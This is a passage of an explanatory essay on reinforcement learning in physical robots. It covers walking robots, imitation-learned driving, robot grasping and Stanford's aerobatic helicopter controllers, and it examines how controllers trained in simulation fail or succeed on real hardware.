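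Brief sensor faults seem to be much less harmful. Schuitema tested these on a simulated walker with two rigid legs and no knees. He either pushed the walker, replaced its hip reading with a random value or let a command run twice as long as intended, on average once every 50 time steps. With the pushes, the walker performed about half as well after the same amount of practice, unless the program skipped the disturbed steps when it updated its estimates. The false readings and irregular timing had no detectable effect.

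The false readings did so little harm because each one causes two errors that largely cancel. Suppose a false reading makes the walker's situation look better than it is by D points. The program raises its estimate for the previous action by an amount proportional to γD, where γ is the discount factor. At the next step the reading is correct again, and the program finds that things are D points worse than it had thought. Schuitema's method passes part of each correction back to earlier actions, with a weight of γλ for the action just before, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The error that remains is proportional to

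γD − γλD = γ(1 − λ)D.

With Schuitema's values, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.92, this is about 8% of D. The calculation assumes that the false reading doesn't change the reward. When he made the false readings ten times as frequent, skipping them did more harm than learning from them, because each skip also erased the program's record of recent actions. The cancellation requires a correct next reading, so it doesn't protect against a sensor that stays broken, like the one in Leo's toe.

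Leo also fell more often as its motors heated up. Under an early hand-written controller, it could take 50 or more steps without falling, but half an hour later it typically fell after five. When the motors cooled down, it walked well again. The resistance of copper wire rises by about 0.39% per degree, so a motor at 75 °C has about 20% more resistance than one at 25 °C and, at a standstill, produces about 16% less torque from the same voltage. For a learning program, actions it had already tried would no longer have the same effect. Schuitema corrected the voltage according to each motor's temperature, and the robot then walked in much the same way between 45 and 70 °C, though it still fell more often above that.

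### A car that lacked examples of mistakes

Pomerleau's ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images, learned by copying a human driver's steering, without a reward or exploration. This avoided the long search for a first reward and the random commands that broke Leo's gears, but ALVINN was vulnerable to distribution shift. A competent driver stays close to the correct position on the road, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of how to get back there. Mistakes can then grow, which Ibarz and colleagues call "compounding errors", and other researchers have derived a bound on how quickly this can happen.

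Pomerleau altered the camera images so the vehicle appeared out of position, and paired them with steering commands that would bring it back. The network could then learn to recover from mistakes the driver had never made. The new commands were essential, because pairing an image from the wrong side of the lane with the driver's original steering would have taught the network to stay there.

Asada and colleagues cite Pomerleau's work as an example of supervised learning, which they say needs many demonstrations and depends heavily on their being correct. ALVINN's difficulty suggests that correct demonstrations aren't enough if they are all alike. Smart and Kaelbling found something similar with their corridor robot, which improved faster when a person had driven it with a joystick, "quite sloppily" by the researchers' own account, than when a simple program had. They attribute this to the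 greater variety of the person's driving, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments used corridors of different lengths. Their robot could also learn from rewards which parts of the driving were worth keeping, whereas a network that only copies would learn the sloppiness as well.

### Robots of the 2010s

By the 2010s, many researchers were using deep neural networks as controllers, and some were collecting data with groups of robots, but the first reward was still hard to find. Ibarz and colleagues describe QT-Opt, a system in which seven robot arms learned to grasp objects from a bin, with success or failure as the only score. Because an untrained controller fails almost every time, they first used a hand-written routine to collect 200,000 attempts, of which 15 to 30% succeeded. As a rule of thumb, they let the learned controller collect data only once it succeeded more than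 20% of the time. The final controller grasped unfamiliar objects in 96% of attempts, so a routine that usually fails can be good enough to start with.

Starting from demonstrations proved less dependable. Researchers commonly begin reinforcement learning with heavy random exploration, and Ibarz and colleagues warn that this can quickly destroy what a controller has learned from a person, leaving it no better than one that starts from scratch. Smart and Kaelbling saw drops in performance that look like milder versions of this problem, and so did Schuitema. Leo explored only 5% of the time, which may partly explain why it recovered.

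Rewards for partial progress helped robots to open doors and insert pegs, but they could also keep a robot from learning a task. A robot rewarded for keeping its hand near a door handle may need to back away and approach from another angle if the handle won't turn. Ibarz and colleagues point out that if this reward is too large, the robot may never discover that it needs to do so. More practice with the same reward formula is unlikely to help, because the formula prevents the exploration the task requires.

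Ibarz and colleagues also report that the same algorithm can produce drastically different solutions from one run to the next. A single hardware experiment, such as Leo's four and a half hours, is therefore weak evidence, whether it went well or badly. Faster learning makes experiments easier to repeat. In 2019 a four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch with two hours of data, and by 2020 a method that also learned a model of the robot needed only about five minutes. Such short training leaves far less time for the gears to break, although these robots also had an easier task than Leo because four legs are more stable than two.

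## Flight records of learned helicopter controllers, 2001 to 2010

The walking robot Leo could usually stand up after a fall and try again, but a helicopter that falls out of the air is unlikely to fly again. Researchers who applied reinforcement learning to helicopters therefore did most of the trial and error in a model, then flew controllers that had done well there. Groups at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford worked this way between 2001 and 2010. Their papers describe some spectacular flights and several controllers that flew well in simulation and badly outdoors, but they contain very little about crashes.

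### Why helicopters are hard to fly

A helicopter doesn't settle by itself when something disturbs it, so it crashes without constant correction. Pieter Abbeel, who worked on the Stanford helicopters, compares flying one to balancing a long pole in the palm of your hand, according to Helicopters Magazine.

The controls also interfere with each other. *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) uses hovering as an example. If the main rotor turns clockwise, seen from above, the body tends to spin the other way. The tail rotor stops the spin by blowing air to the right, but this pushes the helicopter to the left, so it has to lean slightly to the right to stay in place. Turns and climbs cause similar trouble, because extra thrust from the tail rotor makes the helicopter drift sideways and extra work by the main rotor can turn its nose.

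A helicopter controller typically sets four commands. Two tilt the main rotor, one forwards or backwards and the other sideways. The third changes the lift, and the fourth changes the thrust of the tail rotor. On Berkeley's helicopter, a Yamaha R-50 about 3.6 m long, the controller had to set all four 50 times a second. An autonomous helicopter cost about $70,000, according to Ng and colleagues, who checked their model carefully before the first flight because of the danger and expense.

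### Averaging over models at Carnegie Mellon

Any model fitted to limited flight recordings could be wrong, and usually several different models fit the recordings almost equally well. In *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*, Bagnell and Schneider (2001) looked for the controller with the best average performance over the plausible models, rather than the one that did best in the single best-fitting model.

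An invented example shows why this can matter. A helicopter is 1 m from its target, and the controller makes a series of corrections, each proportional to the remaining distance. In the best-fitting model, one full correction removes the whole error. But the recordings are also consistent with a helicopter that responds half as strongly, or 2.2 times as strongly. The table gives the distance from the target after ten corrections.

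| Response of the helicopter | Full correction | 60% correction |
|---|---|---|
| Half as strong as the best fit | 1 mm | 28 mm |
| Best fit | 0 | 0.1 mm |
| 2.2 times as strong | 6.2 m | under 0.1 mm |

If the response is 2.2 times as strong, a full correction moves the helicopter 2.2 m instead of 1 m, which leaves it 1.2 m away on the other side. The next correction leaves it 1.44 m away, and the swings keep growing. An engineer who used only the best-fitting model would choose the full correction. But the full correction leaves an average error of about 2 m across the three models, compared with about 1 cm for the gentler correction.

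Bagnell and Schneider tested their method by flying a helicopter and report that the learned controller was robust and performed well. The helicopter hovered, though Ng and colleagues note that the learning program controlled only the two commands that tilt the main rotor. Bagnell and Schneider rely on earlier work for the claim that averaging leads to safer controllers. Their flight shows that a controller designed this way can work on a real helicopter, but it doesn't by itself show how much the averaging contributed.

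Averaging a controller's results over many models has two weaknesses. A controller that crashes in one model out of a hundred can still have the best average if it does slightly better in the other ninety-nine, so the penalty for a crash has to be very large. Averaging also helps only if some of the models are roughly right. If they all leave out the same force, a controller can do well in all of them and still fail in flight. The Stanford researchers later found such an omission in their own model.

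### Fixed gusts and simulated crashes at Berkeley

Before Ng and colleagues began, someone had designed a controller for the Berkeley helicopter with μ-synthesis, a control-engineering method meant to tolerate errors in the model. It worked in simulation but failed on the real helicopter. Preliminary experiments with two related methods on a similar helicopter also failed. Ng and colleagues mention these attempts briefly, relying partly on a personal communication, and warn against judging the methods by them. They don't describe what the helicopter did, so readers can't tell whether the controller exploited an error in the simulator or the simulator was simply inaccurate.

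To build their own model, the researchers recorded a pilot flying the helicopter for several minutes. They fitted the model to 339 seconds of flight and tested it on another 140 seconds. They used locally weighted linear regression, which predicts the next movement by fitting a straight-line formula to the recordings, giving the most weight to moments that resemble the present one. They also built in some physics, such as the fact that a helicopter facing east responds to its controls the same way as one facing north. The model added random noise to each prediction, partly to represent disturbances that the formula didn't account for.

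This noise made it hard to compare controllers. Suppose one controller averages −100 and a slightly better one −98, but luck can change the score of a single simulated flight by 20 points. If the better controller happens to meet rough air, the search may discard it. When Ng and colleagues tried to optimise such noisy scores, the program failed to learn any reasonable controller.

They solved this with PEGASUS, a method that Ng and Michael Jordan had published in 2000. The program draws all its random numbers in advance and uses the same ones to test every controller. Testing a controller twice therefore gives the same score, which lets ordinary search methods look for better controllers. In a Stanford lecture transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Ng compares the random numbers to gusts of wind, with every controller facing the same gust patterns. He says he would use this approach with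 tens of parameters but not with thousands.

For hovering, the program tested each controller in 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds, a total of 17.5 minutes, each with its own gust pattern. A controller could do well against those 30 patterns and badly against others. Ng and colleagues cite a proof that, with enough patterns, it becomes unlikely that any controller under consideration will do this. But the proof only compares scores within the simulator, so it does not rule out failure on the real helicopter if the simulator is wrong.

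The controller was a small neural network. The researchers chose its connections by reasoning about which measurements each command should depend on. The forward tilt of the rotor, for example, depended on the helicopter's pitch angle, its forward speed and its distance from the target along its forward axis. At each step the program subtracted points in proportion to the squares of the position error, the heading error, the speed and the size of the commands. The penalties for speed and large commands encouraged smooth flying.

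Ng and colleagues say in a footnote that they also penalized the simulated helicopter for reaching a state where the regression had too little nearby data to calculate a prediction. The program treated this as a crash, ended the flight and gave a reward of −50,000. Ignoring the discount factor, this is equivalent to losing almost 29 points at each of the 1,750 steps in a full simulated flight.

The penalty had to be large because every ordinary reward for hovering was zero or negative. If the program had ended the flight without a penalty, a controller could have exploited the reward in the simulator by leaving the recorded states as quickly as possible, because it would then have stopped losing points. With the penalty, the search strongly favored controllers that stayed where the pilot had flown and where flight data supported the model's predictions.

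However, the test for missing data detected only states where the calculation broke down completely, so a state with a few misleading recordings nearby would have passed. The test also made the score jump between "crash" and "no crash". Ng and colleagues report that these jumps made it harder for the program to estimate which changes to the controller would improve the score.

On its first flight, the learned controller kept the helicopter stable. Ng and colleagues plotted about 30 seconds of its hovering against that of a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha to fly the R-50, and the learned controller was steadier. The comparison is short, but the result is impressive for a controller based on less than six minutes of recordings.

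Ng and colleagues next had the helicopter fly three manoeuvres from the most difficult class of a competition for radio-controlled helicopters. One required it to fly backwards around a triangle, turning on the spot along the way. They steered the helicopter by gradually moving its hover target along the route. A helicopter following a moving target always lags behind it, so under the old reward it would have lost points even if it stayed exactly on the route. They feared that it would fly more aggressively to reduce this "fake" error and become less accurate in other directions.

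They therefore changed the penalty to depend on the helicopter's distance from the route instead of from the moving point. That change alone would have given a perfect position score to a helicopter that stopped anywhere on the route, so they also rewarded progress along it, using the kind of added reward that Ng, Harada and Russell had analysed in 1999. The helicopter then flew all three manoeuvres fairly accurately. As with Prescott and Mayhew's simulated vehicle, the researchers noticed the flaw in the reward before they saw a robot exploit it.

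### Flips and funnels at Stanford

Ng recalls in Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers* that he chose to work on helicopters after asking people to name the hardest problems in robotics. He continued this work at Stanford with his doctoral students Pieter Abbeel and Adam Coates. By 2004, the group's helicopter could hover upside down, and Ng told his students that the group had used PEGASUS for this too. The group then moved on to aerobatics. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) gives an unusually full account of what went wrong with the controllers before they worked.

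The aerobatic helicopter was about 1.4 m long and weighed about 6 kg. Abbeel and colleagues decided against deliberate exploration because the best-known methods send the machine to states where its model is poor, and they expected this would always cause crashes. Instead, a pilot flew the helicopter, and the researchers fitted a model to the recorded data, used it to design a controller, and tested the controller in flight. If it flew badly, they added the new recording to the data and repeated the process. They never needed more than three rounds. A theorem by Abbeel and Ng gives conditions under which such a procedure succeeds without exploration.

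Differential dynamic programming produced each controller. This method approximates the helicopter model near a planned flight path with linear formulas, calculates the best controller for that simpler problem, and then repeats both steps around the path that this controller would follow. The approximation is good close to the path and gets worse further away.

The first controllers switched their commands rapidly between low and high values and were unstable on the real helicopter. Abbeel and colleagues fixed this by penalizing changes in a command from one step to the next. They don't explain why the simulator didn't reveal the problem, but a simplified model that leaves out some of the delays between a command and the movement of the rotor blades could easily make rapid switching look more effective than it is, which would be a case of simulation bias.

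The new penalty worked well for funnels, in which the helicopter tilts steeply and flies sideways in a circle with its tail or nose pointing to the centre. It was less suitable for flips and rolls, which require some fast changes. Abbeel and colleagues therefore had the program first plan a sequence of commands for a flight without disturbances, then design the controller with a penalty only for changes that weren't in the plan.

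The researchers spent about an hour choosing reward weights by hand until the helicopter could flip indefinitely in the simulator, but this controller oscillated in flight. The pilot's own flips didn't oscillate, so the researchers again increased the penalty for changing commands, which produced the final controller. Since the heavier penalty solved the problem without a new model, a better reward can sometimes compensate for an inaccurate model.

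During funnels, wind and model errors turned the helicopter slightly away from its intended heading. This made the linear approximations less accurate, so the commands suited the helicopter's position less well and the heading error grew, reaching 20 to 40 degrees. The controllers "often failed entirely".

To stop this, Abbeel and colleagues gave the controller a running total of its past orientation errors,

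I(t) = Σ 0.99^(t−τ) × e(τ),

where e(τ) is the orientation error at an earlier step τ and the sum covers all earlier steps. A persistent error of 1 degree may be too small to cause much correction, but if it continues, the total grows towards 100. The controller issued commands ten times a second, so an old error lost half its weight in about seven seconds. With this addition, the typical heading error fell to 15 degrees and the typical position error was 1.5 m over twelve circuits. Abbeel and colleagues estimate that an expert pilot can fly this accurately for only one or two circuits.

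The same repair, a running total of errors, brought no benefit for position, and the controllers were often unstable when the researchers gave it more weight. They later suggested that this may be because a helicopter can only push directly along the axis of its main rotor, so it can't immediately correct an error in every direction.

Abbeel and colleagues also tried to avoid choosing the reward by hand. The reward had 24 parts, and they applied inverse reinforcement learning to a recording of the pilot to find how much weight to give each part. This method produces a series of candidate rewards that are supposed to bring the controller closer to the pilot's flying. They report that many of these rewards were unsafe to fly, but don't say whether they found this out in the air or in simulation. Instead of using the method's weights, they compared the controller's flying with the pilot's and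 adjusted by hand whichever weights seemed most responsible for the differences.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learns its goal from demonstrations. The method's guarantees apply only to the controller it eventually finds, and a helicopter can crash while testing an intermediate one. The pilot's recordings were still useful, because the researchers learned from them which features of the flight to correct.

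### Airflow missing from the model

*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) summarised the Stanford project and explained a more serious fault in the model. The model predicted ordinary flight well, but during some aerobatic manoeuvres its prediction of vertical acceleration was wrong by up to 3g. If such an error lasted half a second, the predicted vertical speed would be wrong by almost 15 m/s and the predicted height by about 3.7 m.

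The model calculated acceleration from the commands and the helicopter's position, orientation, speed, rate of rotation and rotor speed. But a helicopter stirs up the air around it, and this moving air changes the forces on the rotor. A helicopter that has just entered a manoeuvre can accelerate differently from one that has been churning the same air for several seconds, even if their position, speed and commands are the same. A more complicated formula with the same inputs would give the same acceleration for both. Abbeel and colleagues therefore name the missing information about the air as the key limitation, although they also mention that the blades bend.

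The researchers couldn't easily measure the airflow. But when a pilot repeats a manoeuvre, the air has usually moved in a similar way up to any given point in it, so the time since the start of the manoeuvre can substitute for the missing measurements. They asked their pilot for about ten demonstrations and typically used the best five.

Even an expert doesn't fly a manoeuvre at exactly the same pace each time. Suppose two recordings each contain a half-second when the model's error is −2g, but it comes 0.6 seconds later in the second recording. Averaging the errors by clock time gives two separate errors of −1g. The program must first stretch and shift the recordings so that corresponding moments line up. The average then shows one error of −2g at the correct moment.

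Abbeel and colleagues combined this alignment with an estimate of what the pilot had been trying to do. They treated the intended flight as a hidden sequence of states z that follows

z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise,

where f is the original model and b(t) is a slowly changing correction for its error at time t. Each demonstration is then a copy of the intended flight with noise, a different pace and a gradual drift in position. The program alternated between estimating the intended flight and improving the alignment. A plain average of the demonstrations wouldn't have been enough, because a helicopter may not be physically able to follow it.

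The researchers could also add simple advice. For flips, they told the program that the helicopter should stay in one place, which the pilot had tried but not quite managed to do. For loops, they told it that the helicopter should stay in a vertical plane.

After the alignment, the program fitted a separate correction to the model for each moment of the manoeuvre. To fit the model at time t, it gave data from time t′ the weight

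W(t′) = exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²),

with σ between 1 and 2 seconds. If σ is 1 second, data from one second away gets a weight of 0.37 and data from two seconds away only 0.02. The corrections therefore apply only near the demonstrated flight. A helicopter that drifts far from it meets different airflow, and the model has no good basis for predicting what happens there.

With these corrections, the controllers performed almost perfectly in simulation. The researchers had fitted the simulator to the same manoeuvres, so this is little evidence of how well the controllers would fly. The real flights are much better evidence. In one test, the helicopter flew an airshow, a rapid sequence of manoeuvres including loops, rolls and flips. Its typical distance from the intended path was 3.29 m on the first attempt and 1.75 m after the researchers added the recordings of its own flights to the model.

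They also compared the new method with their own earlier one, which used a flight path written by hand and a single model for the whole manoeuvre. The new method reduced the spread in position over repeated rolls from about 4.6 m to about 2.3 m. The difference was greater for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail pointing at the ground. Attempts with a path written by hand "failed repeatedly", but the helicopter flew the learned path successfully on the first attempt.

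Since the researchers changed both the path and the model, these comparisons can't show how much each contributed. The handwritten path was clearly a large part of the problem for the tic-toc, because the researchers found it extremely difficult to write one that a helicopter could follow. Realistic paths also made the reward easier to choose. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of rewards worked with the learned paths, which was often not the case with handwritten ones. If the helicopter can't follow the path, the reward weights determine which errors the controller favors, so a poor choice of weights can do more harm.

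### Spins, wind and landings without an engine

The improved model still wasn't adequate for chaos, a manoeuvre in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning rapidly about its vertical axis. The spin made the helicopter's behaviour too unpredictable for the existing method, so Abbeel and colleagues redesigned the controller to direct the plane of the rotor, whichever way the nose was pointing.

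The researchers also had to correct for the helicopter's rotation between commands. It was meant to spin at 320 degrees per second, and the controller updated its commands 20 times a second, so the helicopter turned 16 degrees while each command was in force. A command that was correct at the start pointed in the wrong direction by the end. They corrected for half of this turn, 8 degrees, so that the command was right on average. The helicopter then flew the chaos maneuver, although the pilot had demonstrated only flips.

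Wind pushed the helicopter away from the planned path, where the approximations behind its controller were poor. The researchers responded by calculating a new controller from the helicopter's current position every twentieth of a second, looking two seconds ahead. In winds below 5 miles an hour, the helicopter repeatedly completed an airshow without looking ahead, though less accurately. In winds of about 20 miles an hour, it completed manoeuvres that hadn't been possible without the new calculations. In one tic-toc, the wind pushed it so far off the path that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back. Some flights with the older controllers had evidently failed in the wind, but the paper doesn't count or describe them.

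The clearest record of reliability comes from landings without engine power. In autorotation, the helicopter glides down while air flowing through the rotor keeps it turning, then uses the rotor's stored energy to slow its descent just above the ground. If the rotor turns too slowly, the helicopter can't recover. Abbeel and colleagues warn that the large commands normally used to collect data are dangerous during autorotation because they slow the rotor. They therefore estimated most of the model from powered flights, where large commands were safer, and used gentle movements during the glides.

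The controller switched from gliding to slowing down at a height of 9 m and began the final landing at 0.5 m. The researchers found the airflow near the ground difficult to model, so they corrected for it with a simple adjustment to the predicted height. The helicopter made 25 landings without damage. The number of attempts is public, which is rare and allows a rough estimate of the maximum failure rate. If the true rate were above about 11%, 25 successes in a row would have been less than 5% likely.

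### Crashes and pilot takeovers

The computer could fly the Stanford helicopters only while a safety pilot held down a switch on the radio transmitter. If the pilot let go, the transmitter sent the pilot's own commands. The pilot could stop a test of a doubtful controller at once, so a controller could fail in flight without causing a crash.

The computer's commands also included a small offset in one radio channel, which let a receiver on the ground detect whether the computer or the pilot was flying. The offset was too small to affect the helicopter. The group could therefore have counted how often the pilot took over, but none of its papers discussed here gives a number. It did many test flights, because a tank of fuel lasted about eight minutes, long enough for several. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues judged their system nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most manoeuvres, based on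 many successful flights and extensive simulation. Other researchers can't check this judgement without the number of unsuccessful flights.

The only explicit report of a crash comes from *AI Visionary Teaches Humans to Teach Computers*, a profile of Ng in the magazine Manufacturing Business Technology, in which Abbeel says he once crashed a $10,000 helicopter. The profile doesn't connect the crash to a learned controller, and the cause could just as well have been pilot error, a broken part or a lost radio signal.

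The technical papers are also vague about how flights ended. When a controller "often failed entirely" or a handwritten tic-toc "failed repeatedly", the helicopter may have hit the ground, or the pilot may have taken over. Some of these failures may even have happened in simulation. They shouldn't all be counted as crashes, but a project may also have had crashes that its paper doesn't mention. The flight logs that the Stanford group released from August 2008 don't show which failures were crashes, because a human pilot flew all of those flights.

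## Experiments comparing simulated and physical performance

The helicopter papers rarely give a controller's score both in simulation and in flight. Other researchers have run the same controller in a simulator and on a physical machine and compared the results. In some of these experiments, the robot behaved almost exactly as it had in simulation, while in others a controller that had scored well in simulation was useless on the robot.

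### How much noise a simulator needs

In 1992, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Some early attempts seemed to support him. For example, Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi evolved controllers in simulation for a small wheeled robot called Khepera. The controllers performed badly on the real robot, but a few more generations of evolution on it fixed them.

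In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether the amount of random noise in a simulator affected how well controllers worked on the real robot. They used the same robot, a cylinder 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors responded and how much the readings varied, then fitted a simulator to the measurements. In the simulator, they evolved small neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles in a 50 cm square arena and driving towards a desk lamp. For each task, they ran evolution five times with no noise, five times with the measured amount and five times with double that amount. They then loaded the 30 resulting controllers onto the real robot.

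They scored by eye, from 0 to 10, how closely each robot's real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. The table gives the averages.

| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Over both tasks together, the controllers evolved with the measured noise scored two points higher than those evolved without noise. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it's unlikely to be luck. But the scores are subjective, and Jakobi and colleagues don't say whether they hid the noise level from the people scoring.

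One controller developed in the simulator without noise earned a high score by driving around the room indefinitely, always turning exactly 90 degrees. On this route, it never needed to sense anything on one side. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off the route and hit objects on its blind side.

The simulator with too much noise produced the opposite problem. One light-seeking controller used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were barely lit, and the network needed a stronger signal from both at once to drive forwards. In the simulator, the heavy noise occasionally raised both readings enough. The real sensors were quieter, so the robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Jakobi and colleagues call the controller "totally useless"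 on the robot, although it had been close to optimal in simulation.

In this experiment, doubling the simulated noise made the match between simulated and physical performance about as poor as leaving noise out. Both are cases of simulation bias, but the result with doubled noise is more surprising, since engineers often add noise to make a controller more robust. Husbands and Harvey had themselves suggested that noise above the measured level might help by blurring a simulator's faults.

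The measured noise also produced the best behaviour within the simulator, with average quality scores of 6 for avoiding obstacles and 6.8 for seeking light. Jakobi and colleagues think this was a coincidence. Their program judged each controller on only two 20-second attempts. Without noise, this favoured controllers that did very well from some starting positions and very badly from others. With double noise, the same controller could get very different scores from one test to the next.

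Even with a realistic simulator, only two of the fifteen controllers learned to turn both ways, although the researchers had changed the scoring formula for obstacle avoidance to produce this behaviour. The others mostly turned one way or followed walls.

The Khepera robot is unusually easy to simulate. Its motors continually correct their own speed, so each wheel travels roughly the right distance even if the floor is uneven. Jakobi and colleagues warn that their simulation approach would quickly become less practical for robots with more complicated surroundings. They still wanted to evolve some controllers on real hardware.

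### A planner that found errors in its model

Adding noise can stop a program from relying on details of its model, and so can letting the program depart from the model. In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) taught a robot arm with seven joints to swing up a pendulum hinged to its hand and balance it upright. When the robot copied the hand movement a person had demonstrated, the pendulum didn't get even halfway up, because it responded differently in the robot's hand.

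The robot therefore had to learn a model of the pendulum from its own attempts and use it to plan a better movement. Atkeson's *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* is mainly about this planning. Atkeson used locally weighted regression, which Ng and colleagues later used for the Berkeley helicopter. He first combined it with differential dynamic programming, the method behind the Stanford aerobatics, but the combination "did not work at all". Differential dynamic programming worked with models that had a fixed formula, but the more flexible locally weighted model was too inaccurate after so few attempts. Simulated movements often ran out of control. The planner also relied on the model's slopes, meaning how much the prediction changes when the command changes, and these were even less accurate than the predictions.

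Atkeson then changed what the planner had to minimise. An ordinary planner chooses commands u and calculates each state x from the model f, so the plan always obeys the model. His planner chose the states and the commands separately and paid a penalty wherever they disagreed with the model:

cost = Σ [C(x_k, u_k) + λ × |x_(k+1) − f(x_k, u_k)|²].

The first term, C, penalised large commands and departures from the person's demonstration. The second penalised the difference between the next state in the plan and the one the model predicted. A larger λ makes the plan follow the model's predictions more closely.

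Suppose that in the demonstration the pendulum reaches a speed of 1.4 at some moment, but the model predicts that the planned command will produce only 1.0. If the planner penalises the squared distance from each, the best planned speed is

(1.4 + λ × 1.0) / (1 + λ).

The plan copies the demonstration when λ = 0 and follows the model when λ is very large. When λ = 1, the plan is 1.2. This plan is probably wrong too, but the robot can try it and add the result to its data.

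On the real arm, the first attempt was the direct copy, the second got the pendulum a little higher, and the third succeeded. The robot could repeat the successful movement reliably. Values of λ between 100 and 100,000 worked about equally well. Planning failed when λ was too high, and learning failed when λ was zero because the model then had no influence.

Atkeson says that planners that follow their model strictly run into trouble because "the planning process seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost". Kober and colleagues cite his work with Schaal to make the same point about reinforcement learning in general. The swing-up is weaker evidence for this point than that citation suggests. Atkeson reports that letting the plan depart from the model helped, but this also avoided the runaway simulations and the inaccurate slopes, and he didn't measure how much each contributed to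 the problem. The controllers that Jakobi and colleagues examined are clearer evidence that a search can come to rely on a simulator's faults, because the researchers could identify the fault in each case.

A more accurate model would have avoided the problem, but collecting the data would have taken too long. Atkeson calculated that a full model of the arm's response would need 21 inputs, and a robot that learns a task in three attempts can't provide enough data for it. He also considered heavy smoothing, which removes some of the model's errors but also some of the detail that made the flexible model worth using.

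### Correcting a poor model with real trials

Atkeson and Schaal's other remedy was a component that learned directly from the results of real attempts, without the model. They found that this helped compensate for errors caused by the form of the model, which more data wouldn't have removed.

In *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2006), Pieter Abbeel, Morgan Quigley and Andrew Ng of Stanford measured a controller's performance only in real trials, and used an inaccurate model just to suggest how to change the controller after each trial. They tested this method on a radio-controlled car.

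An invented example shows why a poor model can be good enough for this. A car finishes a turn 60 cm too far out. According to the model, each extra degree of steering moves it 20 cm inwards, but the real car moves only 12 cm. The model therefore suggests 3 more degrees. In simulation this removes the whole error, and a program that used only the model would stop there. On the real track the car is still 24 cm out. If the program measures this and asks the model for another correction, the error falls as follows:

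| Real trial | Distance from the correct path | Correction suggested by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 cm | 3 degrees |
| 2 | 24 cm | 1.2 degrees |
| 3 | 9.6 cm | 0.48 degrees |
| 4 | 3.8 cm | 0.19 degrees |

The model is wrong by the same proportion each time, but the error matters less as the corrections get smaller. The model only has to get the direction right and the size roughly right. If the real car moved more than 40 cm per degree, over twice the modelled amount, full corrections would overshoot by more each time, and the program would have to take smaller steps. If the model had the direction wrong, every correction would make the driving worse, but this would at least appear in the program's measurements.

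Abbeel, Quigley and Ng proved that, under certain conditions, their method achieves near-optimal performance on the real system even when the model is approximate. They also reported near-optimal results in practice with a crude model and a few real trials. They later used an extension of the method to design controllers for the Stanford helicopter.

The method reduces simulation bias because a controller can't score well by exploiting the model. But the machine must be able to survive a bad trial, as a model car usually can.

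### When the real machine is easier to control

In most of these experiments, controllers did worse on physical robots than in simulation. Ball paddling is the best-known exception, probably because the elastic string reduced each error before the next bounce.

A small mistake in simulating this effect can completely change the prediction. Suppose each bounce adds 1 mm of sideways error, and the physics multiplies whatever error was already there by a factor *a*. The error after each bounce is then

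e_new = a × e_old + 1 mm.

If *a* is 0.95, old errors shrink with each bounce and the total never exceeds 20 mm. If *a* is 1.05, they grow, and after fifty bounces the ball is about 21 cm off and has probably missed the racket. The two values differ by only about 10%, but a simulator that used 1.05 when the machine's true value was 0.95 would make an easy task look hopeless, and the opposite mistake would make a hopeless task look easy.

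For paddling, this is an explanation after the fact, since Kober and colleagues don't report measuring how strongly the string corrected the ball. But it fits the other cases fairly well. In their survey, they could name only a few robots that still performed at a high level with a controller transferred directly from a simulator. The tasks were navigating mazes, avoiding obstacles, very basic robot soccer and walking on several legs. A wheeled robot doesn't fall over when it makes a small steering error, and a robot with many legs is hard to tip.

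In ball-in-a-cup, small changes in the arm's movement drastically change where the ball goes, and catches that worked in simulation missed by centimetres on the physical arm. The Stanford helicopters tolerated even less error, and their model's predictions of acceleration could be wrong by up to 3g during aerobatics. The accuracy a simulator needs therefore depends heavily on whether the machine corrects errors or magnifies them.

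Engineers can sometimes add this kind of stability themselves. Khepera's motors corrected their own speed, so the evolved network only had to set a target speed. Similarly, in many walking robots, the learned controller sets a target angle for each joint and a motor moves the joint to that angle.

### Varying the physics at random

Besides noise, which changes from moment to moment, a simulator can have a constant fault, such as a floor that is always too slippery. In the 2010s, many researchers handled such faults by randomly changing the simulator's physics between attempts, a method called domain randomization. The robot might weigh slightly more in one attempt and have weaker motors in the next. A controller that works only at one level of friction will then do badly in most attempts, so the search tends to select controllers that work over the whole range.

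Domain randomization resembles Bagnell and Schneider's averaging over helicopter models, but their models were fitted to flight recordings, whereas the range of variation in domain randomization is often chosen by an engineer. According to Kober and colleagues, Bagnell and Schneider's helicopter performed worse when they considered only the best-fitting model, which is some evidence that averaging helped. Kober and colleagues also describe a program that treated uncertainty about the model as noise and learned to swing up and balance a pole on a cart with less than 20 seconds of practice on the physical system.

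Kober and colleagues warn, however, that noise added to make controllers robust may eliminate very precise ones because they are fragile, even if they would have worked on the real machine. Varying the physics can have the same effect. A walking controller that has to cope with both ice and rubber will probably take more cautious steps than one trained for the laboratory floor.

The engineer also has to vary the parts of the simulation that are unrealistic. If the simulated foot grips the floor unrealistically at every level of friction, a controller can exploit that grip in every attempt, even when the friction varies.

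### The Open Ant

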